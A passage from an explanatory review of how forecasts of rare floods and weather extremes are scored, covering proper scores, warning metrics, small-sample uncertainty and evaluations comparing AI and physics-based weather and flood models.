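Daily weather forecasts, however, change their distribution from day to day, so the pooled outcomes can have a different ξ from each day's forecast. In the benchmark, the ideal forecaster issues an exponential distribution every day, with a ξ of zero, but the pooled outcomes have a ξ of 0.25. Scoring each forecaster's ξ against the largest pooled outcomes would therefore favour the climatological forecaster over the ideal one.

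## How should the probability of crossing a flood or heat warning level be scored?

For a flood or heat warning, the predictive distribution F is reduced to a single number, the probability 1 − F(t) that the outcome will pass the warning level t. A flood then counts the same whether it passes the level by a centimetre or by three metres, so heavy tails no longer distort the average score. Scoring is still difficult because rivers seldom reach the levels that matter most.

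### Brier and log scores at a 1% base rate

For an issued probability p, the Brier score is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the river crosses the level and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is −ln p if the river crosses the level and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose a river is above its warning level on 1% of days, and a service issues the same probability every day.

| Probability issued every day | Average Brier score | Average log score |
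|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

When the true chance of a flood is 1%, the correct forecast has the best average on both scores, but a service that always forecasts 0% is only 1% worse on the Brier score. Forecasts of 0% and 2% get the same average Brier score because both are one percentage point off. On the log score, which depends on ratios, 2% does much better than 0.1%.

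### Reliability and discrimination

A useful service varies its probability from day to day. Suppose a second service issues only three different probabilities, with these results over 10,500 days, or about 29 years.

| Forecast probability | Days | Flood days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the forecast probability. Here all three points lie on the diagonal, so the service is calibrated. (The occurrence ratio makes the same comparison for all days at once.) The Brier score splits into three terms that correspond to the diagram. If group k has n_k of the n days, forecast probability p_k and observed frequency o_k, and ō is the overall frequency, then

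$$\overline{\mathrm{BS}}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o).$$

The first term measures miscalibration and is zero here. The second, called resolution, improves the score when the service separates risky days from safe ones, and is 0.00267. The third is the score of a climatological forecast, 0.00943. The service therefore scores 0.00676, which is 28% better than climatology. Its log score is 0.027, which is 51% better than climatology's.

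Now suppose the service divides every probability by ten and issues 5%, 1% and 0.01%. The points move far above the diagonal, and the Brier score worsens to 0.0090. That is still slightly better than climatology, although floods occur on half of the days when the service forecasts a 5% chance.

The relative operating characteristic (ROC) would not reveal this fault. It plots the hit rate (the share of flood days with a warning) against the false-alarm rate (the share of non-flood days with a warning) for warnings issued whenever the forecast probability reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 50% gives a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while a threshold of 10% gives rates of 90% and 3.9%. Plotting the rates for every threshold produces a curve. The area under it is 0.94 here, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what random warnings achieve. Dividing every probability by ten leaves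 the curve unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

The ROC therefore measures discrimination without calibration. Lerch and colleagues note that a forecast can discriminate perfectly and still be uncalibrated. For example, a forecast that gave 2% before every flood and 1% on every other day would have an ROC area of 1. When floods are rare, the false-alarm rate can also be low even if most warnings are false, because it divides the number of false alarms by the large number of days without a flood. When the service warns at 10%, its false-alarm rate is only 3.9%, but 410 of its 500 warnings are false.

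### What a warning is worth

Whether 410 false alarms are too many depends on how much it costs people to act on a warning. In the standard cost-loss model, a user can pay a cost C to protect herself, and loses L if a flood comes and she is unprotected. If the probability of a flood is p, her expected loss without protection is pL, so she should protect herself when p is above C/L.

Suppose a flood day would cost a town €200,000, and barriers that cost €12,000 a day to put up would prevent the whole loss. The ratio C/L is 6%, so the town should act on forecasts of 10% and 50%. Over the 10,500 days it puts up the barriers 500 times, for €6 million, and suffers ten unprotected flood days, for €2 million. Never using the barriers would have cost €20 million, and using them only on flood days would have cost €1.2 million. The relative economic value is the share of the possible saving that the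 forecast achieves:

$$\mathrm{REV}=\frac{E_{\text{climatology}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climatology}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}=\frac{20-8}{20-1.2}=0.64 .$$

E is the total expense, and E_climatology is the expense of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. A forecast's value varies greatly between users.

| Daily cost of barriers | C/L | Best fixed policy | With the forecast | With perfect forecasts | Economic value |
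|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 0.5% | €10.5m (always protect) | €2.5m | €0.1m | 0.77 |
| €12,000 | 6% | €20m (never protect) | €8m | €1.2m | 0.64 |
| €60,000 | 30% | €20m (never protect) | €16m | €6m | 0.29 |
| €120,000 | 60% | €20m (never protect) | €20m | €12m | 0 |

*MW-Nowcast* (2026), which introduces a model for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, uses a common variant of this measure. For each cost-loss ratio, it calculates the forecast's value at every possible probability level for taking action and reports the highest. This hides miscalibration. If the service divided its probabilities by ten, they would never exceed 6%. A town that took them at face value would never act, so the forecast would be worth nothing to it. The variant would still give 0.64, the value the town would have gained by acting at 1%. That figure is right only for users who have studied the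 service's record and adjusted for it.

The cost-loss model also explains why the Brier and log scores disagree about rare floods. Set L to 1 and let α stand for C/L. On a day without a flood, a user with α below p wastes α on protection. On a flood day, a user with α above p loses 1 − α more than she needed to. If users are spread evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1, the average waste is

$$\int_0^p\alpha\,d\alpha=\frac{p^2}{2}\quad\text{without a flood,}\qquad \int_p^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}\quad\text{with one,}$$

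which is half the Brier score in both cases. Giving each user the weight 1/(α(1 − α)) turns the same integrals into −ln(1 − p) and −ln p, the log score.

Under the Brier score, the difference between forecasts of 0% and 1% matters only to users with a cost-loss ratio below 1%, who make up one hundredth of the total. The log score gives users with ratios between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as those between 1% and 10%. That seems more realistic for flood warnings, since moving a car or checking a pump costs very little compared with the damage it can prevent. The Brier score's emphasis on higher probabilities is more reasonable for deciding whether to evacuate a hospital.

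A forecast of 0% may mean only that none of a few dozen ensemble members produced a flood, so analysts who use the log score need probabilities from a smoothed distribution.

### Why hit and false-alarm scores fade as floods get rarer

Many evaluations count yes-or-no warnings instead of scoring probabilities. With *a* hits, *b* false alarms, *c* misses and *d* correct all-clears among *n* days, the simplest score is the proportion correct, (*a* + *d*)/*n*. It approaches 1 for rare events even if the service never warns. The threat score, *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), leaves out the all-clears, but it usually falls to zero as events become rarer.

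Stephenson and Ferro, in *Verification of Extreme Weather*, explain this with a simple model. Let q be the base rate, and suppose that the service issues as many warnings as there are floods. For imperfect forecasts, the hit rate H typically shrinks as the level rises, roughly like a power of q:

$$H\approx h\,q^{k}.$$

Random warnings have a hit rate of q, so k is 1, and better forecasts have a smaller k. For any k above zero, the threat score H/(2 − H) falls to zero as events become rarer, as do two other common measures, the Heidke and Peirce skill scores. Stephenson and Ferro show the same decline in the related equitable threat score for six-hour rainfall forecasts at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. The decline is partly real, because the service misses a larger share of the bigger events. But the scores of almost every imperfect service decline in this way, and when they are all close to zero,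 it is hard to tell good services from bad ones.

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, proposed a measure that estimates the rate of decline instead:

$$\mathrm{EDS}=\frac{2\ln q}{\ln(qH)}-1 .$$

The extreme dependency score is 2 ln q / ln(qH) − 1, where q is the base rate and H is the share of events that were warned of. If H = q^k, the score is (1 − k)/(1 + k) at every base rate. But the formula doesn't include false alarms, so a service that warns every day gets a perfect score of 1. At a base rate of 1%, deciding each day's warning by a coin toss scores 0.74, while a skilful service with k = 0.2 scores 0.67.

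Ferro and Stephenson (2011) criticised the score because it is easy to manipulate in this way and depends on the base rate. Their extremal dependence index uses the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F instead:

$$\mathrm{EDI}=\frac{\ln F-\ln H}{\ln F+\ln H}.$$

Random warnings now score zero, because their H and F are equal. The table applies the measures to a service with k = 0.2 and h = 1.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Proportion correct | Threat score | Extremal dependence index |
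|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.926 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.988 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.9985 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 0.16 | 0.9998 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The index settles at 0.67 and so remains useful for comparing services on rare events, but it can't be used to decide when a service should warn. In the 29-year example, warning at 50% gives a threat score of 0.33 and an index of 0.77, while warning at 10% gives 0.18 and 0.94. The best warning level therefore depends on which measure is used, and neither measure accounts for costs. The town with €12,000 barriers does better with warnings at 10%, and the one with €60,000 barriers does better with warnings at 50%. Stephenson and Ferro recommend issuing probabilities and using proper scores, which leaves the choice of warning level to the user.

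### Google's flood model, by return period

Published evaluations of flood forecasts mostly count yes-or-no warnings, and the results depend heavily on the rules for counting. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) found that forecasts from Google's AI river model up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or better than, same-day estimates from the physics-based Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). The study counted a hit if the modelled and observed flows both passed a given return level within two days of each other. It calculated return levels separately for the model and the observations, so the same return level could correspond to quite different flows.

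Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the same model output for 5,065 gauged river basins. They used return levels from the observations alone and required the modelled and observed floods to fall on the same day. They pooled the rare floods from all basins and tested only the model's estimates of current flow, which should be more accurate than its forecasts.

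| Return period | Floods detected, original rules | Warnings correct, original rules | Floods detected, strict rules | Warnings correct, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50 years | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 years | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Under the strict rules, about 99 of every 100 warnings of a 100-year flood were wrong. Even under the original rules, Google's model missed most floods of this size. It still outperformed GloFAS with either kind of return level, but Li and colleagues point out that local agencies often have better models than GloFAS.

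The strict rules are arguably too strict. If the model predicts a one-day flood a day early, the same-day rule counts both a miss and a false alarm, although residents might have found the warning very useful. Gauges may also record flow by local days while the weather data follow Universal Time, so a peak near midnight can fall on different dates. Li and colleagues reasonably object that an estimate of today's flow is useless if it comes two days late. A rule that accepted early warnings but not late ones would be fairer than the same-day rule or one that accepts both. The 100-year figures also rest on little data, because only about 260 of the basins had a flood that large. If each had one, a detection rate of 6% would mean that the model detected about 16 floods.

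Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, tested the second version of Google's model on more than 1,200 basins. For rivers with gauges, its forecasts six days ahead were about as accurate as the first version's estimates of current flow. Their main measure was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the flow. Both versions produce a full predictive distribution, but the evaluation used only the mean. A forecast can give a 100-year flood a 20% chance while its mean stays well below that level, so this evaluation doesn't measure how good such a probability is.

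### Whose 100-year flood?

Taking return levels from the model's own simulated history cancels out consistent bias in its flows. If the flows are always 30% too low, the model's 20-year level will be too low by the same factor. This is also the only option on rivers without gauges. But it tests whether the model can predict flows that are unusual relative to its own simulations, while whoever maintains a flood wall needs to know whether the real river will rise above a fixed height.

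In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) report both versions for an AI river model developed at ECMWF. They tested it at 2,003 gauges from January 2021 to September 2024, using one-day-ahead weather forecasts and same-day matching.

| Return period | Detected, model's own levels | False warnings, model's own levels | Detected, observed levels | False warnings, observed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
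| 2 years | 31% | 16% | 46% | 59% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 50 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The columns for false warnings give the share of warnings that were false. ECMWF's *AIFL*, a web page about the model, states that it had "zero false alarms across all return periods up to 50 years". With the model's own levels, that is true only from 10 years upwards, where the detection rate is also zero, so a model that never warned would do equally well. According to the paper's conclusion, the model identified a third of 50-year floods, which contradicts the paper's table. The table also shows that the model detected no 20-year floods, yet 12% of its warnings for them were correct. Pooled counts couldn't give both results, so the figures are probably summaries across gauges.

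Using the model's return levels instead of the gauge's can greatly change how rare a flood appears. In January 2024, during Storm Henk, the river at Straimont in Belgium peaked at 56.5 cubic metres per second. This was roughly a 5-year flood by the gauge's record, but at least a 20-year flood by the model's return levels. Taccari and colleagues describe the case as a 20-year flood signal detected six days ahead. They also note that the model's levels are unusually low at this gauge and average about 90% of the observed levels across all gauges.

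Levels fitted to observations can also be wrong. Taccari and colleagues fit a Gumbel distribution, whose shape parameter ξ is zero, to the yearly maxima. For the river with a shape parameter of 0.2 in the first section, this method would put the 500-year level at about 3,360 cubic metres per second even with unlimited data. The river would actually exceed that flow about once in 113 years, and it would exceed the fitted 100-year level about once in 49 years.

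The observed peak is uncertain too. Most gauges record water level, and hydrologists convert it to flow with a rating curve fitted to occasional direct measurements. Few of these measurements come from large floods, so hydrologists often have to extrapolate the curve to estimate the peak. On the same river, recording a 100-year flow 20% too low would make it look like a 39-year flood, and recording it 20% too high would make it look like a 220-year flood. A perfect forecast would then appear to raise a false alarm or miss a flood. Taccari and colleagues discarded both gauges in pairs that had largely the same drainage area but very different flow records, and they name inconsistent rating curves as one possible cause of the differences. Scoring water levels avoids the conversion, and flood warnings usually refer to levels.

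### Seven events in two years

Two years of daily forecasts include, on average, 7.3 days with a 1-in-100-day event. If days were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be 2.7, or 37% of the average. Floods usually last longer than a day, and if each lasts three days, the standard deviation rises to about 64% of the average. Reducing it to 10% would take 27 years of daily forecasts, even if days were independent.

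This uncertainty affects every measure in this section. A service that detects five of seven floods has a hit rate of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 96%. After two years, the example service's reliability diagram would have only about seven days in its 50% group, so the observed frequency there could easily be 30% or 70%.

Evaluations at very high return levels are even weaker. *Hapi* (2026), which introduces an AI land-surface model for the United States, compares flood forecasts at the 200-year and 500-year levels, which it extrapolates from a 44-year model record. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of floods detected with the share of warnings that were correct (1 is perfect). One day ahead, GloFAS scored 0.23 at the 200-year level and 0.20 at the 500-year level. Three days ahead, it scored 0.10 and 0.07. Hapi scored higher than GloFAS in each case, but one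 day ahead both scored lower than persistence, which assumes that the current flow will continue. The typical grid cell had no more than two such events in the test period, and the paper sensibly presents these rankings without significance tests.

### Testing whether one service is better

To compare two services, an analyst can use the Diebold–Mariano test from the earlier sections. If d is the difference between their scores on each day, the test statistic is

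$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k\right)}} .$$

Here γ̂₀ is the estimated variance of the daily differences, and γ̂_k is the estimated covariance between differences k days apart. Test statistics beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. Leaving out the covariances makes the result look more certain than it is. If the correlation is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, the variance of the average is three times what it would be if the days were independent, so 730 days give about as much information as 243 independent ones.

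The choice of score affects how long the test takes. If days are independent, the example service should need about 550 days to reach a test statistic of 2 against climatology with the log score, and about 1,650 with the Brier score. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson argument for the log score, which applies here because the service's probabilities are exactly right. With real forecasts, the log score's advantage could be smaller or disappear.

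Score differences at nearby stations are also correlated. If every pair among 100 stations has a correlation of 0.1, the average difference is only as precise as an average over nine independent stations. A simple precaution is to average the differences over all stations for each day, then test the series of daily averages.

Block resampling deals with both kinds of dependence. The analyst cuts the record into blocks longer than a typical flood, keeping all the stations for a given date together. She draws blocks at random with replacement until she has a record of the original length, then recalculates the average difference. The spread over many repetitions estimates the uncertainty. But if all the floods in two years fall in three weekly blocks, about 5% of the resampled records will contain no flood, and the floods in the rest will all come from those same three weeks, so resampling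 can't show how the services would have handled a different kind of flood.

### Small ensembles and fair scores

A service that gets its probability by counting the members of a 50-member ensemble can issue only multiples of 2%. When the true chance of a flood is 1%, on 61% of days no member will predict one, and the service will issue a probability of zero. With 12 members, it will issue zero on 28% of the days when the true chance is 10%, and a flood on any of those days would make the log score infinite.

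Counting also distorts the Brier score. Suppose each of m members independently predicts a flood with probability f, and the true chance is q. The share of members that predict a flood varies by luck with variance f(1 − f)/m, so the expected Brier score is

$$(f-q)^2+q(1-q)+\frac{f(1-f)}{m}.$$

The last term penalises a model for having members that disagree. With 50 members and a true chance of 1%, a perfect model scores 0.0101, but a model that never predicts a flood scores 0.0100. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, uses this case to argue for fair scores, which are best on average when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. If z̄ is the share of members that predict a flood, the fair Brier score is

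$$(\bar z-x)^2-\frac{\bar z(1-\bar z)}{m-1}.$$

The subtracted term averages exactly f(1 − f)/m, so it removes the penalty. The result estimates the score the model would get with unlimited members. Multiplying the subtracted term by 1 − m/M gives the estimate for M members, so an analyst can compare ensembles of different sizes or predict the benefit of a larger one. Ferro gives similar corrections for the CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS.

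A fair score measures the quality of the model rather than the quality of the probability that the public receives. If a service issues the raw share of 12 ensemble members that cross the warning level as its probability, the noise in that share is a real fault in the forecast, and the service should use the ordinary Brier score, which counts it.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) used a fair score to compare two flood ensembles at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, one with 12 members (A) and one with 32 (B). Both use the same river model but different rainfall forecasts. The data cover eight places in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment and 665 forecast times between May 2024 and July 2025. They scored the forecast time until the river first passed its minor, moderate or major flood level, using a threshold-weighted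 CRPS that treats any time beyond seven days as seven days. To test the difference in scores, they averaged the eight places at each forecast time and allowed for correlation between successive forecasts.

| Flood level | Score of A, hours | Score of B, hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3.291 | 3.736 | 0.031 |
| Moderate | 0.624 | 0.820 | 0.020 |
| Major | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

Ensemble A did better than B at every level, despite having fewer members. The last row, where the evidence looks strongest, mostly shows that B raised more false alarms of major floods. The average difference of 0.001 hours adds up to only about five hours over 5,320 forecasts, whereas a single major flood that A missed completely could have added as much as 168 hours for each forecast that missed it. The small p-value is therefore almost no evidence of which ensemble would give better warning of a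 real major flood.

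## Do AI or physics-based models forecast extremes better, and does the answer depend on the score?

The best AI ensembles now forecast record heat and cold up to ten days ahead better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on almost every proper score. Results for record winds are mixed. The choice of proper score rarely changes the ranking. The ranking changes more often when analysts check the forecasts against different data, or score only the days when a record was broken.

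ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System ensemble, IFS-ENS, had 50 members in 2022, each of which solved the equations of atmospheric motion. AI ensembles use neural networks trained on decades of past weather, mostly from the ERA5 reconstruction. ECMWF also runs a single high-resolution forecast, HRES. Its starting field, here called the HRES analysis, is the main alternative to ERA5 as an estimate of the true weather. HRES has a grid spacing of about 9 km and ERA5 about 31 km, so the two differ most over mountains and coasts.

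### Single forecasts of record-breaking weather

The dispute began with models that issue one value instead of a distribution. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on temperatures and winds that broke local records from 1979–2017. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Physics World reports 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020 alone, though many of these must be neighbouring grid points in the same event. The study appeared in a journal in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute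 of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Developers usually train such AI models to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES produces one possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two confuses differences in the type of forecast with differences in quality.

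In the simulation of the forecaster's dilemma, where one third of the variance is predictable, the ideal mean forecast reaches the level of the top 5% of outcomes on only 0.2% of days. A random draw from the ideal predictive distribution reaches it on 5% of days, as it should. A model can therefore give a perfect mean forecast and still predict far too few extremes.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that such a forecast also underpredicts by more as the analyst raises the threshold and keeps only larger outcomes. Raising the threshold can only increase the average of the remaining outcomes, while the forecast stays the same. Growing underprediction is therefore not evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

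But this argument doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors. On the extreme days of the simulation, the mean forecast and the random draw are both 1.38 too low on average, but the draw has the larger root-mean-square error (1.69 against 1.47). If HRES were a random draw from a correct distribution, it would have larger errors than an ideal mean forecast even on record days. So either HRES leans towards extremes, the reference data favour it, or the AI models really are worse at predicting records.

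Some evidence supports the first two explanations. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast a higher temperature than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80% of the heat records of 2022. A random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be above the mean about half the time. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble that year, and HRES's own starting field served as the truth.

### Record heat in 2022

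Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem of mean forecasts. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with IFS-ENS on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, on a 0.25-degree grid and up to five days ahead. WeatherNext2, the CRPS-trained model mentioned earlier, has 64 members. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, has 56. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into forecasts step by step.

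Wessel and colleagues also included a statistically corrected IFS-ENS, which issues a normal distribution fitted to the forecasts of 2018 and 2019 at each grid point. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same place, calendar month and hour of the day, so a warm night could break one. They used the HRES analysis as the truth. Because the ensembles differ in size, they used fair versions of the scores where these exist.

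The table shows how much each system improved on the raw IFS-ENS three days ahead.

| Score | WeatherNext2 | WeatherGen | Corrected IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all cases | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| Brier score, 90th percentile | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Brier score, records | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, 90th percentile to records | 22–24% | 16–20% | 11–12% |

The scaled CRPS, which gives less weight to places with large uncertainty, showed similar improvements. WeatherNext2 again ranked first on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, but WeatherGen only matched the corrected ensemble. The raw IFS-ENS came last on all five scores. Diebold–Mariano tests on the Brier and threshold-weighted scores favoured the other systems over it in all 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time. The tests can't show how the systems would perform in a year with different heatwaves.

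Much of the AI advantage comes from faults in the physics-based ensemble that a simple correction can repair. Based on the figures in the table, WeatherNext2's CRPS is 25% better than the raw ensemble's but only about 13% better than the corrected ensemble's. National services usually correct their forecasts before issuing them, often with more elaborate methods, so the 13% figure is closer to the difference users would notice.

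By contrast, the correction seems to close the gap completely when forecasts are judged by the share of records they miss, meaning records above every ensemble member. That share was 9–16% for the corrected IFS-ENS, 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, against the 39–45% reported earlier for the raw ensemble. The correction achieves this partly by predicting too many records, and a count of misses ignores those false alarms. Only 72% as many records occurred as the corrected forecasts implied. The raw ensemble predicted too few, with 48% more records occurring than it implied.

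### Further beyond the record

A new record may beat the old one by only a tenth of a degree, so predicting it is a weak test of whether an AI model can predict unprecedented weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore used increasingly extreme thresholds. They took the highest value in ERA5 for each place and calendar month in 1979–2021, and added k times the standard deviation of the yearly maxima for that month, so that k = 0 gives the old record. For cold records, they subtracted from the lowest value in the same way.

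The study compared IFS-ENS with four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The forecasts covered heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, on a coarser 1.5-degree grid. ERA5 was the main reference. The table shows the range of improvements in threshold-weighted CRPS across the four AI systems.

| Extreme and lead time | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
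|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

For wind forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold at the old record, three of the systems improved on IFS-ENS by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen remained better than IFS-ENS at all thresholds and lead times. Ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext2 was 5% worse than IFS-ENS on the threshold-weighted CRPS and 21% worse on the Brier score.

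Wind is also the clearest case in which two proper scores rank the models differently. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast gave the two best forecasts of record winds and beat IFS-ENS on both record scores, but their ordinary CRPS over all wind cases was 19–20% worse than that of IFS-ENS. A service that chose a model by ordinary CRPS would have rejected them.

The large gains for extreme heat call for caution, because only 28 of about 4.8 million cases passed the old record by two standard deviations, and neighbouring points may belong to the same heatwave. IFS-ENS forecasts also implied 8.3 times as many such cases as occurred, so another system could score much better by raising fewer false alarms. Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext2's improvement for heat two days ahead came from cases without a record. When a record did occur, WeatherNext2's ordinary CRPS was slightly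 worse than that of IFS-ENS, at 1.35 against 1.31 °C. This comparison can't rank the systems because it selects cases by outcome, but it does show that the gain didn't come from better predictions of the heat that occurred.

Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a forecast that always rules out records also avoids them. Van Velthoven and colleagues left out a climatological baseline because one built from past data gives zero probability to any new record. That property would have made the baseline informative, as it did for the Swiss heat warnings. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 55–62% reflects knowledge of which days were dangerous.

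The evidence for cold is stronger. In the 203 cases that passed the old cold record by two standard deviations, WeatherNext2's threshold-weighted CRPS averaged 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for IFS-ENS. The AI system's overall lead came from better forecasts of the extremes themselves.

### Which data count as the truth

Van Velthoven and colleagues also rescored the single-valued forecasts for 2020, keeping the same ERA5 records and changing only the data used to measure the errors. The table gives root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead.

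| Records in ERA5 | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, °C | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Heat, °C | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| Cold, °C | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| Cold, °C | HRES analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Wind, m/s | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| Wind, m/s | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

For temperature, the model that shares its origins with the reference data has the smaller error. The ranking also reverses with the reference when all days are scored, so the effect has little to do with extremes. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against ECMWF's own analyses and the AI models against ERA5. HRES still led when they scored every model against ECMWF's analyses, but the table suggests that this choice favours HRES for temperature. For wind, HRES has the smaller error on either reference,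 so its lead is harder to attribute to the choice of reference. The AI ensembles also did worst on wind.

Ensemble comparisons are just as sensitive to the dataset used as truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-heat cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, of which only 317,268 coincided. With ERA5 as the truth, the ranking depended on the score. WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen beat the raw IFS-ENS on the CRPS, the scaled CRPS and the Dawid–Sebastiani score. For records, IFS-ENS had the better Brier score 72 hours ahead, but the AI systems had the better one 84 hours ahead. The 72-hour forecast is for midnight Universal Time, when most land is dark, and the 84-hour forecast is for noon. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat IFS-ENS against ERA5 but came last against the HRES analysis.

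Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same thing. When they switched to the HRES analysis, two-day temperature forecasts from the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 had a CRPS 43–61% worse than those from IFS-ENS. WeatherNext2, which its developers had fine-tuned on the HRES analysis, had a CRPS 31% better than IFS-ENS.

The two studies disagree about WeatherNext2 when forecasts are scored against ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues found it ahead of IFS-ENS for heat records at every lead time, while Wessel and colleagues found no consistent lead. The grids may explain the disagreement. Wessel and colleagues traced much of the AI systems' loss to mountains, where the finer HRES analysis contains local detail that ERA5 smooths away. A grid of 1.5 degrees averages out most of that detail in both datasets.

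Weather stations provide a more independent test, although both ERA5 and the HRES analysis draw on their measurements. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. This is the best evidence that the AI lead for record heat is real, but it also suggests that the 24% lead measured against the HRES analysis was too high. In about half of the station records, every member of even the AI ensembles was below the observed temperature.

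### Recalibrating single forecasts before scoring

Many AI models still issue only a single value. To compare these models fairly with HRES, *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) turns each model's values into probabilities by the same method, isotonic distributional regression. The method assumes only that a higher forecast means at least as high a chance of exceeding any given level. For each level, it sorts the days by forecast and finds the non-decreasing probabilities that best fit what happened. The average CRPS of the resulting distributions is the model's potential CRPS.

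Suppose a model forecasts 28, 30, 32 and 34 °C on four days, and the temperature reaches 27, 33, 31 and 35 °C. The second day passed 32 °C and the third did not, although the third had the higher forecast. The method therefore pools those two days and gives both a 50% chance of passing 32 °C. Repeating this for every temperature threshold gives 27 °C for certain on the first day, 35 °C for certain on the last, and equal chances of 31 and 33 °C on the two days between. The CRPS is zero on the first and last days and 0.5 °C on the other two, so the potential CRPS, averaged over the four days, is 0.25 °C.

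The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, forecasting the mean of the true distribution gave a root-mean-square error of 7.6 and forecasting its 90th percentile gave 12.5, but both had a potential CRPS of 3.52. In real forecasts for 2020 that started from the same ECMWF analysis, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time. The potential CRPS of HRES was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble at the same places, which suggests that the measure is realistic for ordinary weather.

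In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (June 2026) extended the method by replacing the CRPS with its threshold-weighted version. They compared 2020 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, using ERA5 as the truth and thresholds from the lowest to the highest value in 1979–2019. The ranking hardly changed across thresholds, and GraphCast and FuXi were usually best. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, including rainfall, and at every lead time. Results were broadly similar when ECMWF's analyses were used as the truth instead, as expected if recalibration removes most of the difference between the two references.

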